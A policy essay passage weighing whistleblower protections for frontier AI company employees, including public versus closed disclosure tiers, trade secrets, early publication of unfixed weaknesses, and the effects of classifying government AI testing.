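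The danger grows with the number of people who know the detail. Suppose that 50 employees have seen it and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). Any of them could already leak it, but legal protection might raise the chance by reducing their personal risk. A strict limit on detail would tend to lower it.

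Companies also worry about their trade secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every employee disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and algorithms by hiring someone with access to them. The AIWI proposal is narrower because it covers only disclosures that report a danger or a breach of law. An employee rarely needs to publish a training method to show that a model is dangerous, so a limit on detail would also protect most commercial secrets.

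Publishing too soon is the hardest problem to solve. The proposal lets workers go public immediately if the danger is imminent, even about a security weakness that hasn't been fixed. Congress could require anyone who plans to reveal an unfixed weakness to notify an authority first, for example 72 hours ahead. That would help only if someone were ready to act on the notice. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect that by default there will be no clear chain of command for handling such information.

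### Would a closed tier lead to anonymous leaks?

Gitau and colleagues reply that without a public tier, whistleblowers must either stay in official channels that demonstrably don't work or go public and lose all protection. Someone who has decided to go public then has no legal reason to hold anything back, because a careful disclosure and a reckless one are equally unprotected. A public tier could reward restraint by protecting only people who leave out dangerous details.

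How much that would help depends on how many people would switch from anonymous leaks to the protected route. Suppose ten employees would leak anonymously under a closed tier, and each leak has a 20 per cent chance of containing a hazardous detail, so the expected number of hazardous leaks is two. If a public tier persuades five of them to use the protected route, where the chance is 5 per cent, the expected number falls to 1.25. It would take 15 more people using the protected route to bring it back to two. If only one of the ten switched, three newcomers would cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a public tier could increase the number of disclosures while making them less dangerous.

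Perhaps few people would switch. Protection usually means compensation after a long dispute, and the worker has to be identified to claim it. An anonymous source who is never caught keeps their job and equity. AI insiders have also shown considerable restraint without legal reward. The case for the public tier is therefore strongest for people who are willing to be named, or whom the company would identify anyway because so few staff had seen the evidence.

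### If governments classified frontier AI work

The US government has already classified part of its own testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to covered models, subject to nondisclosure requirements, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

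The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had revealed about their testing (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

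Under current rules, the US government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, so a company's own test of whether its AI could help someone make a bioweapon would normally stay unclassified. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because US law makes it secret whoever creates it. Congress could treat frontier AI the same way, although a ban on publishing private research would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

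Classification would help with some of the four cases. Fewer people would see a bioweapons test or access model weights, and those who did would have to follow strict handling rules. But it could close the public tier without giving AI workers a good alternative. The AIWI proposal would not protect workers who revealed classified information, and they could face prosecution. The route to the congressional intelligence committees is for employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies, so it might not cover staff of a company that had only volunteered its model for testing.

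Classified work would also require staff with security clearances. Ganz and Koch note that many people in the AI industry are not US citizens, and most of them could not get a clearance. Some of the staff best able to recognise a danger might therefore never see the results. Staff who do have clearances could lose both their clearance and their job after making a complaint.

Misreported tests would become much harder to expose. Suppose a company advertises that its model has completed the government's review, and an employee knows that the review found serious problems. The employee could not say so publicly without revealing classified findings, and outsiders could not easily check the review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that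 federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

Governments could keep the dangerous details secret without hiding so much else. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption strength that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. If it did the same for AI, an employee could say publicly that a company had released a model against the review's conclusion without revealing what the testers had found.
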